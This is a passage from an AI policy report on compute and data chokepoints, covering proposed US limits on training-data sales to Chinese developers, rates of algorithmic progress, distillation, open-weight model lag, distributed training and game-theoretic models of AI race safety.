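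Surge, Turing and smaller vendors would have to supply the rest. If Surge supplied all of it, its revenue from Chinese customers would equal about a third of its estimated total revenue for 2024. This is possible, since Surge has probably grown, but no public figures confirm it. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive said in December that less than 1% of the company's revenue was Chinese. He may have meant a different period, but if his figure holds for the whole year, even more of the $500 million remains unexplained.

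### A proposal to bar the sales

In September 2026, Dagher proposed that the United States stop its data vendors from selling to leading Chinese developers. He would use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. President Biden used it in February 2024 for Executive Order 14117, on bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and other "countries of concern". By April 2025, the Justice Department had written rules to carry out the order, known as the Data Security Program. Under these rules, a data broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company faces civil and criminal penalties.

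Most expert-made training data falls outside those rules. Section 202.249 excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets that fit that description. A simulated spreadsheet program and its tasks contain no personal information, so those rules do not stop a vendor from selling them to a Chinese developer.

Dagher therefore calls for a new executive order that declares an emergency over the supply of AI development services to countries of concern, followed by a new Justice Department rule. Officials would list the services the rule covered, such as worked examples of expert reasoning and RL environments, and the Chinese developers that vendors could not serve at all. Vendors would have to establish who owned every other buyer and what that buyer would train with the data. They would be liable if they ignored obvious signs of a forbidden sale.

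IEEPA does not let presidents directly regulate "informational materials", a limit known as the Berman Amendment, and the First Amendment protects free speech. Dagher tries to avoid both problems by covering only data that a vendor makes to a customer's specification and exempting datasets open to the public. But Forbes found that some Chinese contracts are for off-the-shelf datasets, which vendors sell to several customers. Such a dataset resembles a book more than a custom service, so vendors would have their strongest legal defence for the products that are cheapest to resell.

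Dagher expects the rule to be enforceable because data vendors have only "a handful of well-known customers". Mercor fits that description for now, since nearly all of its revenue comes from companies that develop foundation models. But according to 茄子, Mercor expects start-ups and large ordinary companies to bring in more revenue than those developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030. There are also many more vendors than large customers. An inspector could watch four big vendors fairly easily, but a Chinese developer could turn to dozens of small ones.

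He also hopes that insiders will report violations. Under existing law, a $300 million fund pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties in such cases. The largest vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors, but these contractors may not know which developer will receive their work.

### Responses in Washington and Beijing

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have restricted these sales. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills on export controls and espionage in August, but the measures described in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* do not cover sales of training data. In November, lawmakers pushed for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

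Representative Michael McCaul suggested a different approach in August. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that he said vendors should lose access to government contracts if they help companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. The Pentagon designated Tencent as one in 2025, and Tencent disputes the designation. Surge reportedly supplies Tencent and has worked with the US Army and Air Force. A contract condition could cover off-the-shelf data without relying on IEEPA, but it would not affect vendors with no interest in government work. In October, the advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy also called for targeted limits on sales and closer scrutiny of federal contractors.

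A year earlier, Hovde (2025) made a milder proposal in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, arguing that the Bureau of Industry and Security should monitor data vendors' foreign ties, including foreign investment in American vendors. Monitoring would not stop any sales, but it could give officials better evidence than an estimate passed between executives.

China may be considering limits of its own. Dagher writes that its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about restricting transfers of their important training data abroad. The ministry does not appear to have confirmed this, and Dagher does not say what a rule would cover. This is not enough evidence to conclude that Beijing has decided to control training data.

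### Would a ban slow Chinese developers?

A ban could cut Chinese developers off from new data, though it could not take back what they already have. Developers test their models, find tasks the models still cannot do, and return to vendors for more data. A developer that had only its old data would gradually run short of tasks hard enough to teach its models anything.

Chinese developers also benefit from work that vendors have done for American ones. ChinaTalk cites reports that Chinese developers buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. Even if an exclusive contract prevents a vendor from reselling a product, the vendor can use what it learned from the first customer to avoid the same mistakes for the next. Surge advertises on its website environments from "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

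A developer that lost access to tested products would need more compute as well as more money. If the useful share of its tasks fell from 90% to 50%, for example, it would use up to 80% more compute per useful task. For developers already short of chips, this is the most important part of Dagher's case.

Other suppliers could reduce the damage. The Australian company Appen increasingly serves Chinese model developers, according to The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor itself plans to open an office in Asia next year and win more customers there, including Chinese ones. Rules under IEEPA would normally still apply to an American company's foreign branch, but an independent vendor in Singapore could hire many of the same contractors.

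China is building its own supply too. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance that pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) per task. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for experts to do more of this work. Dagher replies that Chinese vendors are still far behind. He cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. But a ban would give Chinese vendors more customers, as the chip controls did for Huawei, and they could expand without rare machines or years of factory construction.

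The cost to American vendors would be modest overall but heavy for some. The reported $500 million is about 5% of Slator's $9.3 billion estimate for the whole market. Mercor could easily absorb the loss, while AfterQuery would lose about half its revenue. Micro1's founder says his company already does not sell to Chinese developers, according to Inc. Russia, though he would also benefit if his competitors had to stop.

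A ban on selling data to China would also help American developers less than a ban on selling chips, because data is non-rival. A chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China can go to another customer, but banning the sale of a dataset leaves American developers with the same data as before. They would benefit only if vendors used the freed expert time to make data for them, or if Chinese competitors fell behind.

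### What would count as success

Dagher considers any policy that raises China's costs an improvement. That standard is low, because nearly any ban would meet it, even one that cost American vendors more than it cost Chinese developers.

A better test would compare how far Chinese models trail American ones on office work and long coding tasks with how far they trail on general knowledge. Purchased environments matter most for the first kind of work, while general knowledge depends more on pretraining. If Chinese models fell several more months behind on office work and coding within a year or two, but not on general knowledge, the ban would probably have had an effect. A shortage of chips would be a less likely explanation, because it should slow both kinds of progress. The gap on office work and coding might stay the same because Chinese developers had started training on the outputs of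 American models instead. In that case, the ban would have raised their costs without preserving an American lead.

Governments could also pursue the narrower goal of keeping particular datasets away from buyers they have not checked. Environments for biology or cyberattacks would be obvious candidates, and the rule could apply to buyers from any country. It would succeed if vendors knew who held such data and refused suspicious buyers. Deciding what to include would be hard, however, because an environment for ordinary coding can also make a model better at finding security flaws, as ChinaTalk points out.

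### Can data identify developers?

Unlike compute records, data vendors' records can reveal what a developer wants its model to be able to do. Roko's Basilisk describes a request from Tencent for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A cloud provider would see only how many chips Tencent was using and for how long.

The same records are less useful for finding unknown developers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which regulators already know about. They also include newer companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, and a vendor might notice a newcomer like these before it starts a large training run. But banks also buy from Mercor, so a purchase does not show that the buyer trains models. A developer that wanted to stay hidden could write its own tasks, generate them with an open-weight model or buy them abroad.

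Data controls are therefore more likely to slow some known developers than to identify all the important ones. Chinese companies that rely on American vendors would lose the most, and the delay would probably last months rather than years. A government that wanted to use data to learn about developers could begin by requiring vendors to report their sales in a few sensitive fields. The reports would show officials how much of this trade exists before they decided whether to ban it.

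## How capability reaches developers outside the chokepoints

A developer without enough chips to train a frontier model can still obtain one that is nearly as capable. It can wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute it needs, train on the outputs of a stronger model, download a published model, or pool chips at many distant sites. Pooling has so far produced only small models. The other routes have helped developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay within months of them.

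### Better algorithms need less compute

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Most estimates of it also include the effect of better training data. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell partly because algorithms improved and partly because chips became cheaper.

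If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it takes only a tenth as much is:

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln r months

Suppose a leader has just reached a new capability with 10²⁶ FLOP. Another developer could reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months if r is 3, 15 months if r is 6, or 10 months if r is 16. The chips for the final run would then cost about a tenth as much, and the follower's model would be far below California's compute threshold.

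The most cited value of r, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The paper treats better algorithms as if they increased the size of each model and its dataset by a constant percentage every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, from the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the cost of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates.

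Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, within which the algorithms and data stayed the same while the compute varied. The average was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of:

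e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The full range is 1 to 50, mainly because k, the effect of extra compute on the score, is so uncertain. One Llama family gives a factor of about 4 and another about 20. A small k makes progress look fast because it would then take a great deal of compute to match a year's improvement in algorithms.

The highest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after one developer has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, takes a series of capability levels and, for each, fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold,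 and several lines rested on only two or three models.

A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 had produced this result. Both used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do, so later models could easily match them with less. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44× per year, but the median stayed at 16×. It is harder to answer the objections that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute with each answer. The critic's forecast for one capability level still implied that the compute needed would fall about 13-fold in a year. The author forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

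At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a rate of only 1.6 when data and model size are both fixed. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, argues that better data probably accounts for much of the improvement that other studies attribute to algorithms. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including RL, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

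| Source | Yearly reduction in compute | What it covers | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 59 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1 to 50) | Models at the frontier of capability | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2 to 50) | All training, best guess | 12 months |
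| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 7 to 10 months |

The catch-up rate is the most relevant measure of how long a chokepoint holds, because a follower benefits whether it saves compute through its own ideas, better data or another company's model. But the higher catch-up figures probably overstate how quickly followers match a leader on work that benchmarks don't test.

A small developer may also gain less than a large one from a new algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older type of network called an LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute for the same result in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a twenty-sixth as much in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. That estimate is very uncertain because the experiments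 stopped at 10¹⁸. If the pattern holds, some of the measured progress came from leaders training larger models, and a follower with few chips could not get the full benefit by copying the design.

Followers also have to learn what the leaders are doing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Knowing that a method works saves a follower from testing many that do not, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. A follower still needs perhaps three months for a new training run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when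 the followers publish their methods.

### Why followers gain access but leaders stay ahead

Rising efficiency makes an existing capability cheaper, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the capability that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. If a leader can use 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower 10²⁵, a sixfold rise in efficiency for both lets the follower train a model that would earlier have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the leader one that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶. The follower gains access to new capabilities without reducing the tenfold gap.

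Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to widen the gap, because they increase their spending faster and keep some of their discoveries to themselves. In their model, followers could still catch up when leaders get close to a performance ceiling, because each gain in efficiency then brings followers nearer to them. For example, programs for recognising handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps.

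An attacker needs only a model good enough to carry out the attack, even if a leading developer has since built a better one. The better model may help defenders, but in some fields, such as biology, attack could be much easier than defence.

Evidence supports both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed for a fixed score fell about 50-fold in roughly two years, or close to 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

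The fixed score was low, at 15% after correcting for guesses, so the 8,000-fold fall is weak evidence of how soon a small developer could match a frontier model. Mertens and colleagues also calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out most reinforcement learning. Their results still suggest that government restrictions on compute would affect who leads much more than who can eventually reproduce last year's models.

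### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer with full access to the stronger model can distil it using the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. A competitor usually sees only the text, so it collects the model's answers to many questions and trains on those that pass a check.

This costs little compared with training a frontier model. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output, that would come to:

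100,000 × $15 = $1.5 million

The leader's chips generate the text, so a developer that cannot buy advanced chips can still benefit from them.

Tests by DeepSeek show how much a smaller model can learn this way. The company trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

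| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's performance on these tests, but the smallest lost more than half of it. Distillation can save more compute in a narrow field such as mathematics than across a wide range of tasks, where Epoch AI thinks it probably reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. The evidence is limited. For example, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of several methods its developers used.

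A distilled model may also do well on the tests its developer had in mind but worse on others, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. To make a model reason reliably in many settings, the developer usually still has to run its own RL, which takes chips and training environments. Leading developers can also keep their strongest models for internal use or selected customers.

The leading American developers have all complained about distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing the same with Claude, and counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Google has reported that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to learn how it reasons, according to Fast Company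 Middle East.

These counts come from companies with a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot check them against the companies' records. Even if the counts are accurate, the amounts of data involved differ greatly. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 100 billion tokens, the average exchange had about 7,700 tokens. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced about 1.2 billion. Researchers have distilled R1 with around 4 billion tokens, so DeepSeek's reported use seems too small to explain much of its success. MiniMax's could have made a real difference to the later stages of training.

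The share of Chinese developers' progress that comes from distillation remains disputed. If distillation accounts for most of that progress, leading developers could slow their competitors by restricting access to their models, and a follower could never overtake the model it was copying. If Chinese developers owe more to their own research, leading developers would lose customers and gain little time from such restrictions.

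### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can get its capabilities without training a model themselves. They need only enough hardware to run it, and they can train it further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The developer cannot recall the copies. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, users can also remove a model's safeguards, often with very little compute.

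Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first achieved the best open model's current score. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the average lag in general capability was about three months in October 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a longer lag in cyber capabilities. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on short cyber tasks and on simulated networks that take many steps to break into. The model did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months, and about as well on the networks as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 well below the best closed American models for cyber work, though probably the best open-weight model at its release.

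| What the tests measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | When |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | Since January 2026 |
| Cyber capability (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

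The gap shows no clear trend. It has narrowed by AISI's tests, which had put it at six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, but widened slightly by Epoch AI's general measure. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leader discovers a new way to improve models, such as training them to reason, and narrowing as others work out how to do the same. If so, a four-month gap could mean that followers are keeping up or that the leaders have not made a major advance recently.

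Open-weight models have come this close with much less training compute. Epoch AI gives these estimates of compute and scores on its capabilities index:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Parameters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | Yes |
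| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the compute. The gap is within the margin of error, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Better algorithms, better data and distillation may all have contributed, but the figures do not show how much each did.

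The estimate for Kimi K2.5 is more reliable because Moonshot has disclosed more. The model has 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, on top of the nearly 16 trillion it had used for Kimi K2:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Its successor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the model rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. About ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both claims could be true, since a model can match the leaders on some benchmarks and trail them in cyber work. Epoch AI's October figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in cyber work is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

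Kimi K3 may have taken far more compute to train than K2.5. But even ten times K2.5's training compute would be 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold and about a ninth of the estimate for Grok 4.

This route depends on capable developers continuing to publish their models. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but has since moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu moved towards open models after the success of DeepSeek's R1. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing, companies that now build on their models would have to rely on older ones, but the developers themselves would be no further from the frontier.

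### Training across distant sites

A group without a large data centre could instead combine chips in many places. The American company Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024. It has 10 billion parameters and read a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest training run of this kind, has 72 billion parameters and read about 1.1 trillion tokens:

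6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and less than a tenth of the compute behind Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download.

Communication is the main technical limit. In ordinary training, the chips combine their proposed changes to the parameters after every step, and a step takes seconds. With 72 billion parameters and two bytes for each, one full set of changes is 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes:

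144 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,152 seconds, or about 19 minutes

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site take hundreds of training steps by itself before sharing the result. If the sites communicate once every 500 steps, the same transfer adds about 2.3 seconds per step, and compressing the changes reduces this further. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so training usually becomes less efficient as more sites take part. In the simplest version, each site must also hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers.

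Even with better communication between sites, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days, more than volunteers are likely to have to spare. Large companies are less constrained because they can connect their data centres with fast private cables. Google, for example, trained Gemini Ultra across several sites. Training over long distances is thus more likely to help a rich company or a state that wants to avoid attention than to bring small developers to the frontier. The American export rule counts linked data centres together, but inspectors would still have to discover the links.

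### What a few months are worth

Developers can combine several of these routes. A company with few chips can start with a published model, train it on outputs from a better one and apply methods that the leaders discovered the year before. Restricting compute may therefore delay followers without reducing their number. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The chip controls probably explain only part of that delay.

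The delay could grow if American developers' new data centres increase their lead in compute. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. The delay could shrink if China obtains more chips or if the leading developers reach a performance ceiling.

A six-month lead can be enough to prevent some kinds of harm. A developer whose model becomes good at finding security flaws could give it to the companies that maintain important software before others have a similar model. Those companies would then have to repair the flaws and get the repairs to users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and GLM-5.3 was able to exploit that delay despite being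 more than six months behind the frontier.

Some defences, such as developing and distributing a vaccine, can take years, so a lead of a few months in biology would be useful mainly for testing models, warning governments and deciding what not to publish. If the leading developer instead spends those months building and selling its next model, followers will reach the old capability before anyone has prepared for it, and they will have a stronger model to learn from.

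## How the number of developers affects racing

A lead of a few months gives a developer time to test its models and warn others, but it will use that time only if it thinks it can risk the delay. The fifth claim in the case for chokepoints is that having fewer developers makes such restraint easier. Formal models of technology races partly support this claim, but they also suggest that the number of developers often matters less than how strongly each one wants to keep the others from winning.

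### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a number μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

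The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions have no effect because those teams never finish.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A team does not care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

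The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 5, a team that drops every precaution gains only a fifth of the distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 0.5, it gains twice that distance, so a weak team can beat a strong one by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in three situations that differ in what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices at which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

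In the no-information case, teams do not know anyone's capability, even their own, so all n teams choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and those wins now carry ε more risk. The gain and the loss balance when:

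s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

More teams therefore mean less safety, up to the limit of s = 1. In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. In the public-information case, every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

### From ten teams to two

With public information, only the two best teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s × (1 − e) to it. The runner-up has no reason to overtake once these are equal:

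s − Δ = s × (1 − e), so s = Δ ÷ e

With full enmity, the leading developer's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up. If it took any more precautions, the runner-up could win by dropping nearly all of its own.

The expected lead follows from the number of teams. If capabilities fall evenly between 0 and 1, n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps with the same average size. The gap between the best team and the second-best is one of them, so the expected lead is 1 ÷ (n + 1), and:

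expected risk = 1 − 1 ÷ (n + 1) = n ÷ (n + 1)

This gives 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. It agrees with the paper's general formula, 1 − μ ÷ (e × (n + 1)), when μ and e are both 1. The table also shows the result when enmity is half as strong, using the paper's formula for that case.

| Number of teams | Risk with full enmity (e = 1) | Risk with half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
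| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts and are more useful for comparison. Going from ten teams to five lowers the risk by only about 8 percentage points at full enmity, and so does going from five to three. Halving enmity among five teams lowers the risk as much as removing three of them. Going from two teams to one lowers it the most, because a single team has no reason to give up any safety.

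A policy can also change both the number of teams and the enmity between them. If a chip embargo cut the field from five teams to three but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 67% to 75%. Export controls that target one country's developers could plausibly have this effect, though it would be hard to tell how much hostility they had added to an existing rivalry.

### Which assumptions produce the result

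In the public-information case, more teams increase the risk because the top teams' capabilities are closer together. This depends on capabilities having a fixed maximum. If capabilities instead followed an exponential distribution, in which a few teams can be far ahead of the rest, the expected lead and the risk would be the same for any number of teams. Real developers differ greatly in compute and staff, so adding a weak tenth developer may hardly affect the leader.

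With private information, more teams can even make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks for two sets of values:

| What teams know | μ = 1, e = 1: two teams | μ = 1, e = 1: five teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

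When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two, so adding teams lowers the risk. But if everyone knows everyone's capability, having five teams instead of two makes a close rival more likely and more than doubles the risk.

The model also assumes that the race has one finish and that the highest score always wins. In practice, followers have been matching the leaders' earlier capabilities within months. A developer that expects to have nearly the same capability soon loses less by finishing second, so it has less reason to take risks to be first. This reasoning fails if the first developer gains an advantage that followers can't undo, such as an AI that greatly speeds up its own research.

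### Luck and the value of information

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. They modelled two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety, and gave the first state this chance of winning:

e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues'.

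Risk generally rises with m. When m is low, luck mostly decides the race, so cutting corners brings little benefit. The value of m also determines whether states should know each other's capabilities. Public information can lead a state that is far behind to stop competing, but it can also reveal that two states are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher.

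Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the two countries were close in space technology and led the United States to hurry its own programme. The examples show that both effects are possible, but not how often either occurs.

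It is hard to say where frontier AI falls on this scale. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will help, which suggests a high m, but the gains from new methods, such as training models to reason, have been less predictable. Developers also know a lot about each other's released models but much less about models still in testing.

In a further change to the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, since a state can cause an accident while testing a system that never wins. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. They modelled only two states, but the incentive to take fewer precautions would probably be stronger with more.

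### Dangerous laggards

The gap between competitors can make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds off on deploying unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys early despite the risk, and the shared risk falls once it catches up.

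A simplified example shows why, using Armstrong and colleagues' values for success and disaster. Suppose a laggard can deploy an unfinished system with a 30% chance of winning at once and a 20% chance of disaster. Otherwise nothing changes. If V is the value of waiting, deploying is the better choice when:

0.3 + 0.5 × V > V, so V < 0.6

For a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits, the value of waiting is V = 1 − e, where e is enmity, so it gambles when enmity is above 0.4. If it has caught up and has an even chance of winning safely, V is 1 − e ÷ 2, and it gambles only when enmity is above 0.8. The threshold is also 0.8 for a weaker laggard that is sure to lose if it waits and has a 5% chance of winning at once instead of 30%.

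A partial restriction on a chokepoint could therefore be worse than either a strong one or none. If chip limits left a hostile rival slightly too far behind to win safely, but close enough to win by taking risks, they would create the dangerous laggard described in the model. Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can backfire, because competitors who have been avoiding the riskiest version of a technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer.

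### Simulation games

Players in a game can act out the bargaining, deception and politics that models leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, they chose policies and divided their research effort among AI projects, openly or in secret. Facilitators decided the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice.

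When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it until late in the game. In almost all the games, facilitators offered teams the choice to delay deploying their most advanced AI. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to delay, even though many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

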